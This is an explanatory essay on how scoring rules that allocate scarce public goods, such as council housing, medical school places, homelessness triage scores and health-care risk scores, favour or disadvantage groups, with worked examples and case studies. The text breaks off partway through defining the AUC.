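# Scoring rules that allocate scarce places: how their design favours or disadvantages groups

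## How a score decides who gets a scarce place

A scoring rule for a scarce public good turns facts about each applicant into a score and allocates places in order of score. Public bodies use such rules for subsidised flats, school and university places, child care subsidies and donor organs. Far more people want these goods than can have them, and most governments have decided not to allocate them by price. The computer scientist Sanmay Das notes in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2022) that this decision varies from place to place, and that Iran, for example, has a market in kidneys.

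England has far fewer subsidised homes to let each year than households waiting for them. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Social housing allocation* (2020) reports that 1.16 million households were on council waiting lists in March 2019, and that there were 314,000 lettings in the year before. That is one letting a year for every 3.7 households waiting, and most of those households have some claim to help.

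### Four ways of choosing

The simplest method is a queue, which favours people who applied early and stayed where they were. The MP John Hall complained that people who moved across a council boundary came off one list and never got onto the other (Hansard, 1968). A queue also ignores need, which was the complaint in *Ahmad, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Newham* (2009). Newham, in east London, put most households with a recognised housing need into a single band and let each advertised flat to the bidder who had been in the band longest. Two lower courts thought this unlawful because a family in worse conditions could lose to one in better conditions, but the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Neuberger called the system "rough and ready" but also clear, cheap to run and easy for outsiders to check.

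A lottery gives every entrant the same chance of a place, regardless of their characteristics or how long they have waited. It appeals most where many applicants will never get a place. A queue, which shares out waiting, is reasonable if everyone eventually reaches the front. If most people never will, only the chance of a place can be shared equally.

Under official discretion, a person or committee judges each case. This method copes best with unusual circumstances that a form would not cover, but it also rewards whatever the decision-makers value. Das gives the standard cautionary example, the Seattle committee that decided in the 1960s who would receive dialysis. Its members relied heavily on their own ideas of social worth, in which economic status counted for a good deal.

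A score favours applicants whose circumstances the rule counts. By the early 1980s, points were the usual method of allocating British council housing. *Concepts of need in housing allocation* (Spicker, 1987) reported a 1982 survey of 312 council schemes, of which 216 used points, 66 used date order and 30 relied on discretion, which councils called "merit". Spicker, a former lettings officer, traced the preference for points partly to politics. Councillors wanted equity, which seemed to require consistency, and this pushed officers towards needs they could measure. Breaking published rules looked corrupt, and officers also needed a quick method because councils lost rent on empty homes. The result was a narrow idea of need, with overcrowding counted in 196 of the schemes and problems with stairs in only 12.

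Using points did not in itself make allocation open. In 1966 the MP Graham Page complained about the secrecy of councils' waiting lists and points systems, according to Hansard (1966). There has also been some movement away from scores. A government paper of 2000 advised English councils to replace detailed points with a few broad bands, and Newham dropped its points scheme in 2002. Many systems now mix the methods. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) describes a common design that ranks applicants by tier, then by waiting time within each tier.

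In recent years agencies have added statistical predictions, such as who is most at risk of long-term homelessness or of dropping out of school. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, link this to a wish for efficiency when resources are short. Whether such a score helps a group depends on what it replaces, and Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, recommend starting from that comparison. A crude score may be better than a prejudiced committee but worse than a lottery.

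### From application to outcome

A scoring system works in stages, and a group can gain or lose at any of them.

Applicants must meet eligibility conditions before anyone calculates a score. In Scotland, anyone aged 16 or over may join a housing list, but the Scottish Government's *Housing allocations* states that this gives no right to an offer. Most English councils restrict whether people without a local connection can join. People turned away at this stage are never ranked, so a comparison of the applicants on the list will miss them.

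The public body then collects facts from forms, interviews or existing records. The law may limit which facts count. For example, Scottish landlords must disregard income and length of residence in the area. They must also disregard age, with exceptions for some specialist housing.

Designers next choose the target, the quality or outcome that the score should capture. Das distinguishes giving the good to those in greatest need, those who would end up best off, and those who would gain most from it. Nobody can observe these directly, so designers use proxies, such as the number of bedrooms a household lacks.

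Weighting combines the facts. In the simplest version, if $x_{ik}$ is applicant $i$'s rating on factor $k$ and $m_k$ is the multiplier for that factor, the score is

$$S_i = \sum_k m_k x_{ik}.$$

When every factor runs over the same range, the weight of factor $k$ is the share of the total score it can contribute, $m_k / \sum_j m_j$, where $m_k$ is its multiplier. Officials can pick the multipliers by hand, or a statistician can derive them from past data. Neither method guarantees that the weights are linked to results. For example, *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) points out that the weights of the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that ranks homeless adults for housing, are not based on data about what happened to the people housed.

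Some bodies then adjust the score, for instance by adding points for a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The allocating body ranks the applicants and makes offers down the list until supply runs out, unless a rule sets an earlier cutoff or reserves some places for a named category. Baker and Granby, in *Priority points, minimum thresholds*, discuss a London borough's rule, accepted by the High Court, that applicants needed a minimum number of points to bid for a home. When applicants tie under choice-based letting, as Glasgow City Council's *Allocation Policies* describes it, the home goes to whoever has held their priority longest.

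Placement, the matching of a successful applicant to a particular flat or school, can undo much of the ranking's effect. Spicker gives the example of large families, who gain little from extra points for family size because they compete only with one another for large houses. If the council owns few such houses, the points don't help. He also cites a 1975 study by Niner, who found that the type of scheme made little apparent difference to who got housed. Young families moved quickly and single people slowly under every scheme, because councils mostly owned family-sized homes. Any claim about the effect of weights therefore has to be checked against the supply of places.

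The last stage is the outcome, such as whether the tenant keeps the flat, the student graduates or the transplant patient survives. An agency that does not record outcomes cannot tell whether its score measured the target.

### Ten applicants and four flats

In an invented example, a council has four identical flats and ten eligible applicants. Group A is five households that have long lived in the district, and group B is five that arrived more recently. The council rates each household from 0 to 10 on overcrowding, ill health and waiting time. The first scoring rule adds the three ratings, and the second doubles the waiting-time rating before adding them. Bold marks the four households that receive a flat.

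| Applicant | Overcrowding | Ill health | Waiting time | Score, equal weights | Score, waiting time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | **21** | **29** |
| A2 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 18 | **27** |
| A3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 16 | **26** |
| A4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| A5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| B1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | **23** | **28** |
| B2 | 8 | 9 | 3 | **20** | 23 |
| B3 | 10 | 7 | 2 | **19** | 21 |
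| B4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| B5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

A group's receipt rate is the share of its applicants who receive the good. Under equal weights, one of the five A households and three of the five B households get a flat, so the receipt rates are 20% for A and 60% for B. If the council doubles the weight on waiting time, A2 and A3 get flats instead of B2 and B3, and the rates become 60% for A and 20% for B, even though no household's circumstances have changed.

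That change also reduced the other two weights. Each factor began with a third of the possible score, but afterwards waiting time had half, and overcrowding and ill health had a quarter each. Baroness Hale made the same point in the Newham case, saying that a court that orders a council to give one factor more weight is also ordering it to give the others less, at the expense of people who are not in court.

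The switch happens in steps. With overcrowding and ill health always weighted equally, the results for every possible weight on waiting time are these:

| Weight on waiting time | Receipt rate, group A | Receipt rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 36% | 20% | 60% |
| 36% to 44% | 40% | 40% |
| 44% to 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Above 75% | 80% | 0% |

At a weight of 100%, the score works as a queue and group B gets no places. A lottery would give each group an expected receipt rate of 40%. Weights between 36% and 44% also produce a 40% rate for each group, but they select households A1, A2, B1 and B2, whereas a lottery would give A5 the same chance as B1.

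Changing the weights affects the groups' receipt rates so strongly because the groups have different ratings on the factors. Group A averages 8 for waiting time and 4 for overcrowding, while group B averages 3 and 8. If both groups had the same spread of ratings on all three factors, changing the weights would change which households received a place but not the groups' receipt rates. So in a real scheme, the factors to look for are heavily weighted ones on which groups differ.

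Moon and Guha give a more general formula, which also covers systems that sort people into categories and treat everyone in a category alike:

$$G_s(B) = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,s}\,P_i(B)}{N_s}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of places, $N_s$ the number of applicants in group $s$, $n_{i,s}$ the number of them in category $i$, and $P_i(B)$ the chance that someone in that category receives a place. Under a strict ranking, $P_i$ is 1 for categories the supply fully covers and 0 for those it never reaches. In the category where supply runs out, $P_i$ is the number of places left divided by the number of applicants in that category. Moon and Guha show that under such a ranking the ratio between two groups' receipt rates can grow without limit as places become scarcer. Applicants in the top categories take all the places, and the receipt rate of a group with few members in those categories falls towards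 zero. A cut in supply can therefore widen the gap between groups even when the scoring formula stays the same.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

The best-known early case of a score that disadvantaged particular groups is from St George's, a medical school in London. In the 1980s it had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places a year. Staff rejected three quarters of applicants on the written application and made offers to about 70% of those they interviewed, so the first screening mattered most. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, wrote a program to do this screening. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he wanted to save labour and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues sorted applications and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its decisions matched the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time. From 1982 the program did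 all the initial screening.

The program was designed to reproduce the selectors' past decisions, so its close agreement with them showed only that it copied them well, including their prejudices. The school took this agreement as proof that the program worked. The application form did not ask about race, but the program used surname and place of birth to classify applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law, found that a non-European name could put an applicant at a disadvantage of 15 points and that women were at an average disadvantage of 3 points.

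In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls a test from 1986. He asked the operator to enter one half-finished application as a white man's and then as a non-white woman's, with nothing else changed. The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, so the man would have been interviewed and the woman rejected. The 18-point difference is exactly the sum of the penalties for being non-white and for being female.

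Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school. In February 1988 the commission concluded that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

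As Lowry and Macpherson stressed, the program reproduced a bias that the selectors already had, and going back to the selectors would have kept it. The program did make the bias easier to detect, because an investigator can read a 15-point penalty directly, unlike a panel's habits. For four years this helped little. Many staff did not know what the program contained, while others had noticed the rules about names and birthplaces but accepted Franglen's assurance that the effect was marginal. Collier writes that when the operator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential.

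### Direct and indirect disadvantage

The penalty for a non-European name is a direct disadvantage, because the rule itself singles out a group and treats its members worse. The disadvantage was still direct even though the program used surnames and birthplaces, since it used them only to identify the group. Indirect disadvantage arises when the same rule applies to everybody but members of some group meet its terms less often. In the ten-applicant example, doubling the weight on waiting time indirectly disadvantaged the recent arrivals, although the formula does not include group membership.

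A well-meant rule can indirectly disadvantage a group. Shelter's *local authority allocation schemes* describes a council that wanted to favour families with children. Officers applied the policy in a way that kept a household with a disabled adult from being offered a suitable home, and the High Court held it unlawful. People consulted for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government also feared that bars on applicants with rent arrears or a record of anti-social behaviour fell hardest on the young, the homeless and some vulnerable groups, though this is testimony rather than measurement. British law lets a body keep a rule that indirectly disadvantages a group if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Direct racial discrimination has almost no such defence.

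Direct and indirect disadvantage also need different evidence. Reading the rule will usually expose direct disadvantage. Indirect disadvantage shows up only in receipt rates, which require a count of applicants as well as of winners. At St George's, 12% of students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These figures don't show that St George's was fairer, because nobody knew how many people with such names had applied to either school. The commission therefore recommended that the national application form include a question about racial origin. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that minority applicants would have to identify themselves to be protected.

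## What applicants are asked and what counts as evidence

The program at St George's used a form that applicants had already filled in, whereas the VI-SPDAT uses answers that a homeless person gives aloud, often to a stranger, in about seven minutes. The VI-SPDAT's scoring rules are public, and several research teams have compared its scores across racial groups, so it is an unusually clear example of how the choice of questions can favour some applicants.

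Community Solutions, a nonprofit, and OrgCode, a consulting firm, created the VI-SPDAT by merging two questionnaires. Community Solutions had used a survey called the Vulnerability Index in a national campaign to house homeless people. OrgCode had a short screening version of its longer assessment, the SPDAT. OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) Version 3 Workbook* (2020) dates the merger to the summer of 2013. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had just begun to require local homelessness agencies to use a standardised assessment, and the new questionnaire was free and needed no training.

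The VI-SPDAT was designed for triage, to show who should get a full SPDAT assessment first. In the full assessment, a trained assessor interprets a person's answers and checks them against other evidence, which takes time that busy agencies don't have.

### The seventeen points

The second version of OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* for single adults (2015) has 27 numbered questions and awards points as follows.

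| Component | What earns the point |
|---|---|
| Age | 60 or older |
| Sleeping place | Usually sleeps outdoors or anywhere other than a shelter or similar programme |
| Length of homelessness | A year or more without a break, or at least four episodes |
| Emergency services | Four or more contacts in six months with hospitals, ambulances, crisis services, police or jail |
| Risk of harm | Attacked while homeless, or threatened or tried to harm self or others in the past year |
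| Legal issues | A current legal problem that could bring jail or fines or make renting harder |
| Exploitation | Forced or tricked into things, or does risky things such as selling sex or sharing needles |
| Money | Owes money, or has no income |
| Daily activity | No planned activities that bring happiness |
| Self-care | Cannot manage basic needs such as washing or getting food |
| Relationships | Became homeless partly through a breakdown with a partner, family or friends |
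| Physical health | Any of six items, including chronic illness, disability and pregnancy |
| Substance use | Drink or drugs have cost the person a home or would make it hard to keep one |
| Mental health | A mental health problem, head injury or disability has done so, or makes independent living hard |
| All three | Scored on physical health, substance use and mental health |
| Medications | Does not take prescribed medicine, or misuses or sells it |
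| Abuse and trauma | Abuse or other trauma caused the current homelessness |

Each component counts for one seventeenth of the total score, or about 6%. Most components give one point for any yes answer, so a person with liver disease, a disability and HIV gets the same single point for physical health as a person with liver disease alone. Physical health, substance use and mental health together account for 4 of the 17 points, because a person with all three kinds of problem gets a bonus point. A score of 0 to 3 leads to no housing intervention, 4 to 7 to an assessment for rapid re-housing (a short-term rent subsidy), and 8 or more to an assessment for permanent supportive housing (a long-term subsidised home with services).

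Suppose a woman of 45 has lived in a shelter for two years after her family put her out. She has chronic lung disease, and she once lost a flat because of depression and a shelter bed because of drinking. She has been to the emergency room four times since spring and has stopped taking her prescribed antidepressants. If she says all this, she scores 8. With the same needs, she would score 6 if she kept quiet about the drinking, losing one point for substance use and one for the bonus. She would score 4 if she had also stayed away from doctors and so had no emergency visits or prescription, and 3 if she hid the depression as well. A score of 3 would put her in the band that gets nothing.

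### How a question can miss need

Some components depend on contact with services. The emergency point goes to people who turn up at hospitals or deal with the police, but not to equally ill people who avoid both. Applicants can score for not taking prescribed medication only if a doctor has prescribed it, and for chronic illness only if they know they have it. The designers made one allowance for this by giving the physical-health point to anyone who avoids help when sick. But the third version, released in 2020, added an early question about "diagnosed, documented, disabling conditions", which is harder to answer yes to without a doctor and paperwork. Any group with worse access to medical care is at a disadvantage on questions like these.

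Other components depend on applicants admitting things people usually hide. The form includes questions about selling sex, running drugs, sharing needles and selling prescribed painkillers, and a truthful yes raises the score. Applicants may refuse to answer any question, but on nearly all of them a refusal scores zero, the same as a no. The designers softened one item by asking whether applicants would be interested in a place in a programme for people with HIV, rather than whether they have HIV.

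Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, quote an assessor from an earlier study in Minnesota who thought some of the questions "even seem incriminating". Another assessor there said that staff used to coach clients to appear free of problems, because programmes preferred such clients, but now had to ask them for the opposite. Wilkey and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Thomas that compared VI-SPDAT results with established scales for trauma, addiction and psychiatric symptoms and found very weak correlations.

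In Los Angeles, applicants were not supposed to know that disclosing more about their problems could raise their scores. The instructions to case managers, quoted in The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing*, told them not to volunteer the score or explain the scoring. Chantel Jones, a Black woman living in a shelter on skid row, scored too low for housing, and her case manager could not tell her why. A couple of years later she took the survey again with a case manager she trusted and said more about her drinking and her mental health. She scored higher, and about a year after that she had a studio apartment.

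A questionnaire can also fit one population better than others. According to Wilkey and colleagues, at least part of the VI-SPDAT came from research on a mostly white, male and chronically homeless population. They suggest that the relationships question may suit Black applicants badly, because Black Americans may have more relatives in their social networks and may be less inclined to blame family for an eviction when the whole family has faced the same discrimination. This is plausible, but their data cannot test it. A clearer case came from a Los Angeles nonprofit, where a terminally ill cancer patient risked a low score because they had not been homeless for long. The physical-health component is worth one point, however serious the illness.

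### Measured gaps between racial groups

Wilkey and colleagues at the consultancy C4 Innovations analysed assessments made between 2014 and 2018 in and around Portland, Seattle, Tacoma and Roanoke. Tacoma's county used a modified questionnaire, so their pooled figures cover the other three places. Among single adults, 63% of white people scored 8 or more, compared with 58% of people of colour. In a regression, the odds ratio for people of colour relative to white people was 0.76, ranging from 0.84 in Portland's county to 0.53 in Roanoke.

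The report overstates the result when it describes people of colour as 32% less likely to get a high score. An odds ratio of 0.76 means 24% lower odds, and because high scores were common, the difference in the actual shares is even smaller, about 9%. For families, the pooled data showed no significant effect of race on getting a high score, although most of the communities had used the single-adult form for families too.

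Race predicted the answers on 11 of the 16 components that come from interview questions (the seventeenth component is age). White adults were more likely to score a point on eight of those 11. People of colour were more likely to score on the other three: sleeping outdoors, lacking daily activities and being unable to manage self-care.

The largest dataset is from Los Angeles. *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System*, by the technology news organisation The Markup, analysed about 140,000 assessments made between 2016 and 2022 and obtained through a public records request. It counted how many people reached the top priority group, which in Los Angeles began at 12 points.

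| Share in the top priority group | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016 to 2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Adults aged 25 and over, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

Adjusting for year, area, sex, veteran status and age group shrank the gaps only slightly. On every component, Black adults earned the point less often than white adults. The widest gap was on substance use, where 24% of Black adults and 35% of white adults earned the point. Physical health, mental health and emergency services followed, with gaps of 7 or 8 percentage points each. Among young people, the mental-health gap was 15 points.

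These figures fit the idea that Black applicants disclose less, or see doctors less, but they don't prove it. In 2022 Black people were about 9% of the county's population and 30% of its homeless population. Discrimination in housing and work may make Black people homeless who would otherwise have kept their housing. If so, homeless Black people could be healthier on average than homeless white people, and an accurate questionnaire would give them lower health scores. Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of need that does not come from the questionnaire.

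*Chronically Inaccurate?* (Rehn, 2026) analysed 57,767 records from Utah covering the VI-SPDAT, the full SPDAT and the family versions of both. It tested whether people with similar overall vulnerability scored differently on particular items depending on their group, and found that people of colour, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than their counterparts. It also followed people over time and found that, among those who did not get housing, people of colour had one of the highest rates of return to shelter. This is evidence against the view that they scored lower because they needed less help. However, returning to shelter is only one sign of need, and a test of particular items can miss under-reporting by a group that withholds information equally on all of them.

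Rehn also found that the full SPDAT gave more consistent results than the short questionnaire. Repeat scores agreed more closely when the same assessor did both interviews, and agreement declined after six months. An applicant's score therefore depends partly on who conducts the interview and when.

### The designers' reply and the housing figures

OrgCode argued in its May 2020 workbook that communities expected too much of the tool. It said the tool was for triage and did not decide who got which housing, and that nobody could establish the severity of a person's needs from self-report alone. The firm also said its national dataset did not support the claims of racial bias. Where local analyses had found people of colour worse off, it listed the tool itself as one possible cause, along with poor administration, systemic racism and flawed local policies.

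The form gives this defence some support, but not in every score band. A score of 8 leads only to "an assessment for" supportive housing. A score of 3 leads to no housing intervention and no further assessment that could catch a mistake, and people who understate their problems are the most likely to score this low. Los Angeles also applied the scores more mechanically than the designers wanted. Staff who match people to vacancies told The Markup that they started with the 17s, then the 16s and 15s, and moved down the list when someone did not meet a building's conditions. Later in 2020 OrgCode announced that it would phase out support for the questionnaire, partly because of the questions about race.

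The other reply is about who gets housed. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, which runs the system, found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population, while Latino people were slightly underrepresented. An agency spokesman said that researchers working with the agency had found that the tool could favour certain racial groups, but that placements did not reflect this.

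This is a serious point, because the score is only one stage. Case managers can argue for a client, and some buildings accept only veterans or people with a particular condition. But the claim is hard to check, because the agency counts people who found a home themselves together with people the system placed. Scores do seem to matter for placement. Fewer than 9% of adults who scored 11 were listed as matched to a home and waiting to move in, compared with more than 33% of those who scored 17. At most, it follows that something else in the system may have offset the lower scores. Black applicants could still have received fewer places than they would have with a better questionnaire.

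### Federal rules and the newer tools

According to Wilkey and colleagues (2019), federal regulations require each local planning body to run a centralised or coordinated system that gives people an initial, comprehensive assessment of their needs. Under HUD's guidance, the process should be standardised and people with the greatest needs should come first. HUD also prohibits assessment tools that would discriminate by race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics. It does not endorse a particular questionnaire, so agencies can stop using the VI-SPDAT and still assess people's needs.

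Many have done so, but unevenly. San Bernardino County in California posted the third version of the form as late as November 2024. Los Angeles kept using its survey while researchers built a replacement. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, scores people from administrative records instead of their answers.

Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues (2026) say in *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework* that many areas are replacing the VI-SPDAT with a questionnaire called the Housing Prioritization Tool. They studied its scores in a Midwestern city between November 2022 and February 2024. White participants averaged 25.85 and Black participants 21.01, while men averaged 26.64 and women 22.04. The two gaps combine, and Black women scored 9.5 points below white men.

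With other variables held constant, the racial difference fell to 1.3 points and the gender difference to 3.1. The evidence for the adjusted racial gap is also weaker than the abstract suggests, because the abstract gives a p-value below .001 but the reported test statistic corresponds to about .02. The gender difference runs the opposite way from Utah, where men scored lower, but white people scored higher in both studies. Replacing the questionnaire can evidently change which sex gains while leaving the racial gap in place.

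### Requiring proof

Self-reported scores can also be too high. Evelin Montoya, who matches people to homes in Los Angeles, told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". The Los Angeles scores also jump in frequency between 7 and 8, where the form starts to recommend supportive housing. The reporters did not look into the cause, but assessors raising scores to reach that threshold would produce this pattern. This helps applicants whose case managers know the scoring and are willing to stretch it, and disadvantages those whose case managers are new to the job.

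One remedy is to demand proof, but this shifts the advantage to people who have documents. The third version of the form, OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), has assessors warn people at the start that some answers may need to be verified through other sources. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) examines which facts a rule requires applicants to prove. When a rule ranks applicants by priority class, an applicant must be able to distinguish herself from everyone in lower classes, but she need not distinguish herself from people in higher ones. If disabled applicants come first, for example, a disabled man without a diagnosis looks the same to officials as an applicant with no disability, and he can lose the last place because of it. When a rule reserves places for a category, applicants need to prove only that they belong to it. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based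 Allocation* concludes that designing the allocation rule also means designing the evidence.

Agencies can lighten the burden by checking fewer claims. *Selective Verification in Centralized Admissions* (2026) shows that, when schools rank applicants in tiers, a claim needs checking only if it could change whether the applicant reaches the cutoff. If the cutoff is 19 points and a claim is worth 5, an applicant with 12 verified points will lose even if the claim is true, and one with 20 will win even if it is false. An applicant with 16 has to produce documents because the claim decides the outcome. In practice, the final cutoff is not known in advance, so the method counts the applicants who might still rank above the claimant.

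### Removing the reason to falsify

Checking catches some false claims. Another approach is to design the rule so that applicants do not benefit from lying. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) derive such a rule in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*. They define falsification as any effort or money people waste on changing their score, such as when parents give a false address to get into a good school or doctors exaggerate a patient's priority for a transplant. Falsification also harms people other than those it displaces. After a scandal over manipulated liver allocation in Germany, organ donation fell by 20 to 40%.

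In their model every applicant has a natural score $s$, the one that honest answers would produce, and can raise it to $t$ at a cost $c(t\mid s)$. The cost includes effort, fear of punishment and discomfort at lying, measured as a fraction of what the place is worth. The rule gives an applicant with score $s$ a probability $\alpha(s)$ of receiving a place. Nobody gains by falsifying if, for every pair of scores,

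$$\alpha(t)-\alpha(s)\le c(t\mid s).$$

An ordinary cutoff breaks this condition. Suppose the cutoff is 8 and each false point costs a fifth of the value of a flat. An applicant with a natural score of 5 would gain by spending three fifths of a flat's value to turn no chance into a certainty, but at a score of 3 or below he would gain nothing by lying. A better-connected applicant, with a friendly doctor or a lawyer in the family, might pay only a tenth per point, and he would gain by lying even from a score of 0. The cutoff therefore favours applicants who can falsify at low cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta cite work on school choice showing that families who gamed their priority got better places at other children's expense.

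Under a falsification-proof rule, the chance of a place rises gradually with the score instead of jumping at a cutoff. If each false point costs an applicant a fifth of a flat's value, the chance can rise by at most 20 percentage points per point of score. One such rule gives a 10% chance at a score of 6, 50% at 8 and 90% at 10. An applicant at 6 who lies her way to 9 raises her chance from 10% to 70%, but the lie costs her exactly what she gains. If a false point costs only a tenth of a flat's value, the chance has to rise more slowly with the score, so it goes up to 30% at 6 and down to 70% at 10. Easier cheating therefore lowers the chances of the applicants with the strongest claims, even if they never cheat. If officials can't tell who can falsify at low cost, the rule has to be gradual enough that even the applicant with the lowest cost gains nothing by lying.

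How the chance of a place should rise with the score depends on how the cost of falsification grows. If each additional false point costs at least as much as the one before, Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that each point should raise the chance by an amount equal to the cost of the first false point. If each additional false point costs less, as when one forged document can support a small lie or a large one, the best rule is typically S-shaped, with the steepest rise around the lowest score at which the designer would want to give someone a place.

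For that second kind of cost, Perez-Richet and Skreta also compare the honest rule with the rule that best directs places to the applicants the designer values most, without requiring honesty. The latter relies on deserving applicants paying to inflate their scores, which separates them from the rest. The honest rule directs places slightly less well but spares everyone that expense, and they prove that no applicant is worse off under it, whatever their natural score. In one of their numerical examples, the honest rule loses 6.25% of the benefit from well-directed places and raises applicants' welfare by 144%. It is the best rule overall if the designer cares enough about applicants' costs or about the wider damage from cheating. The case for it is stronger when falsification is costly or when the score is only weakly related to what the designer values.

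The proof that nobody loses applies only to goods without a fixed supply, such as certificates. When the number of places is fixed, Perez-Richet and Skreta argue only that the total gain to applicants can still be large and the loss from less accurate targeting small. Their model takes the honest score as the right starting point and assumes that it rises with the value the designer places on helping the person. Chantel Jones's first score was too low because she had disclosed too little, and a rule that removes the reward for exaggeration would not have raised it.

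## What the score is built to predict

Good questions and honest answers help the right applicants only if the score predicts the right thing. A public body has to choose what the score predicts, and a different choice can send places to different groups even if the form stays the same. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that people who examine a rule for discrimination tend to look at the facts it uses, such as age or race, when what it predicts often matters more.

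### Four targets and three applicants

Present need is how bad an applicant's circumstances are today. Baseline risk is the chance of a bad outcome if the applicant receives nothing, and the treatment effect is how much the good would change that chance. The fourth target, cost, is what the applicant costs public services. If $r_i$ is applicant $i$'s baseline risk and $q_i$ is the chance of the same bad outcome with the good, the treatment effect is

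$$e_i = r_i - q_i.$$

Suppose three people want one supported flat, and the bad outcome is a hospital admission, an arrest or death within two years. Petra sleeps outdoors with an infected leg and avoids hospitals. Quentin lives in a hostel, drinks heavily and is often in hospital or police cells, and having a flat would probably not reduce those stays much. Rosa is in a shelter after leaving a violent partner. She is becoming depressed but would probably recover in a safe home.

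| Applicant | Present need (0 to 10) | Risk without the flat | Risk with the flat | Treatment effect | Public spending last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 9 | 60% | 35% | 25 points | £4,000 |
| Quentin | 6 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | £38,000 |
| Rosa | 4 | 50% | 15% | 35 points | £12,000 |

Ranking by need gives the order Petra, Quentin, Rosa. Ranking by risk gives Quentin, Petra, Rosa, ranking by treatment effect gives Rosa, Petra, Quentin, and ranking by cost gives Quentin, Rosa, Petra. If nobody gets the flat, the council should expect 1.9 bad outcomes among the three. Housing Rosa lowers that to 1.55, while housing Quentin, who is at the highest risk, lowers it only to 1.8.

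Risk and treatment effect give the same ranking if the good cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, because the effect is then a fixed multiple of the risk. But here the flat cuts Rosa's risk by 70% and Quentin's by about 13%. A designer who ranks by risk in order to prevent the most harm is therefore assuming that the people in most danger are also the easiest to help. Another defence of ranking by risk is the moral position that the person in most danger has the strongest claim even if the flat does little for them, which data about outcomes can't settle.

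### Spending as a proxy for illness

Cost is easy to measure from billing records, though it is seldom what a health programme is meant to address. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

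Spending depends on how ill a person is and how much care they get. Black patients had worse access to care, so they generated less spending than equally ill white patients. Suppose the programme takes anyone with predicted spending of at least $10,000, and each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a white patient but $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient qualifies with five conditions and a Black patient needs seven. With the real software, Black patients were likewise considerably sicker than white patients who had the same score. It predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so anyone who tested it only against spending would have found nothing wrong.

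Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. With the software's manufacturer, they also tried a new target that combined predicted illness with predicted spending. This removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score. Illness is closer to need than spending is, but it doesn't measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme, and neither exercise tested whether the newly selected patients would have gained more from it.

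### Rebuilding the Los Angeles questionnaire

The VI-SPDAT had a vaguer target, "vulnerability", with no agreed outcome to check it against. Between 2020 and 2023 a team led by researchers at two Los Angeles universities supplied one and rebuilt the scoring around it. CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* describes the work. The target, which the team settled with two community panels, was whether a person had at least one adverse event in the two years after the assessment. Five kinds of event counted:

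- an emergency or inpatient visit at a county health facility
- a mental health crisis episode at a county facility
- a jail booking or probation
- a diagnosis of a substance use disorder at a county facility
- a death recorded by the medical examiner

The team linked 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people, made between July 2015 and October 2018, to county records of these events. It used about two thirds of the assessments to develop the new scoring and held back the other 24,398 for the final test. A program assigned points to each answer according to how well that answer predicted an adverse event.

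Some of these people had received housing in the meantime. If housing prevents hospital visits, people who scored high and were housed will look safe in the records, and a program trained on those records may wrongly treat their answers as signs of low risk. Narayanan and colleagues describe a medical model that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk of complications. It did so because hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they did well. The Los Angeles team adjusted its data to remove the effect of housing, so that the new score would estimate baseline risk.

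To measure accuracy, the team used the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who had an adverse event above a randomly chosen person who did not:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_i > S_j \mid Y_i = 1,\ Y_j = 0),$$

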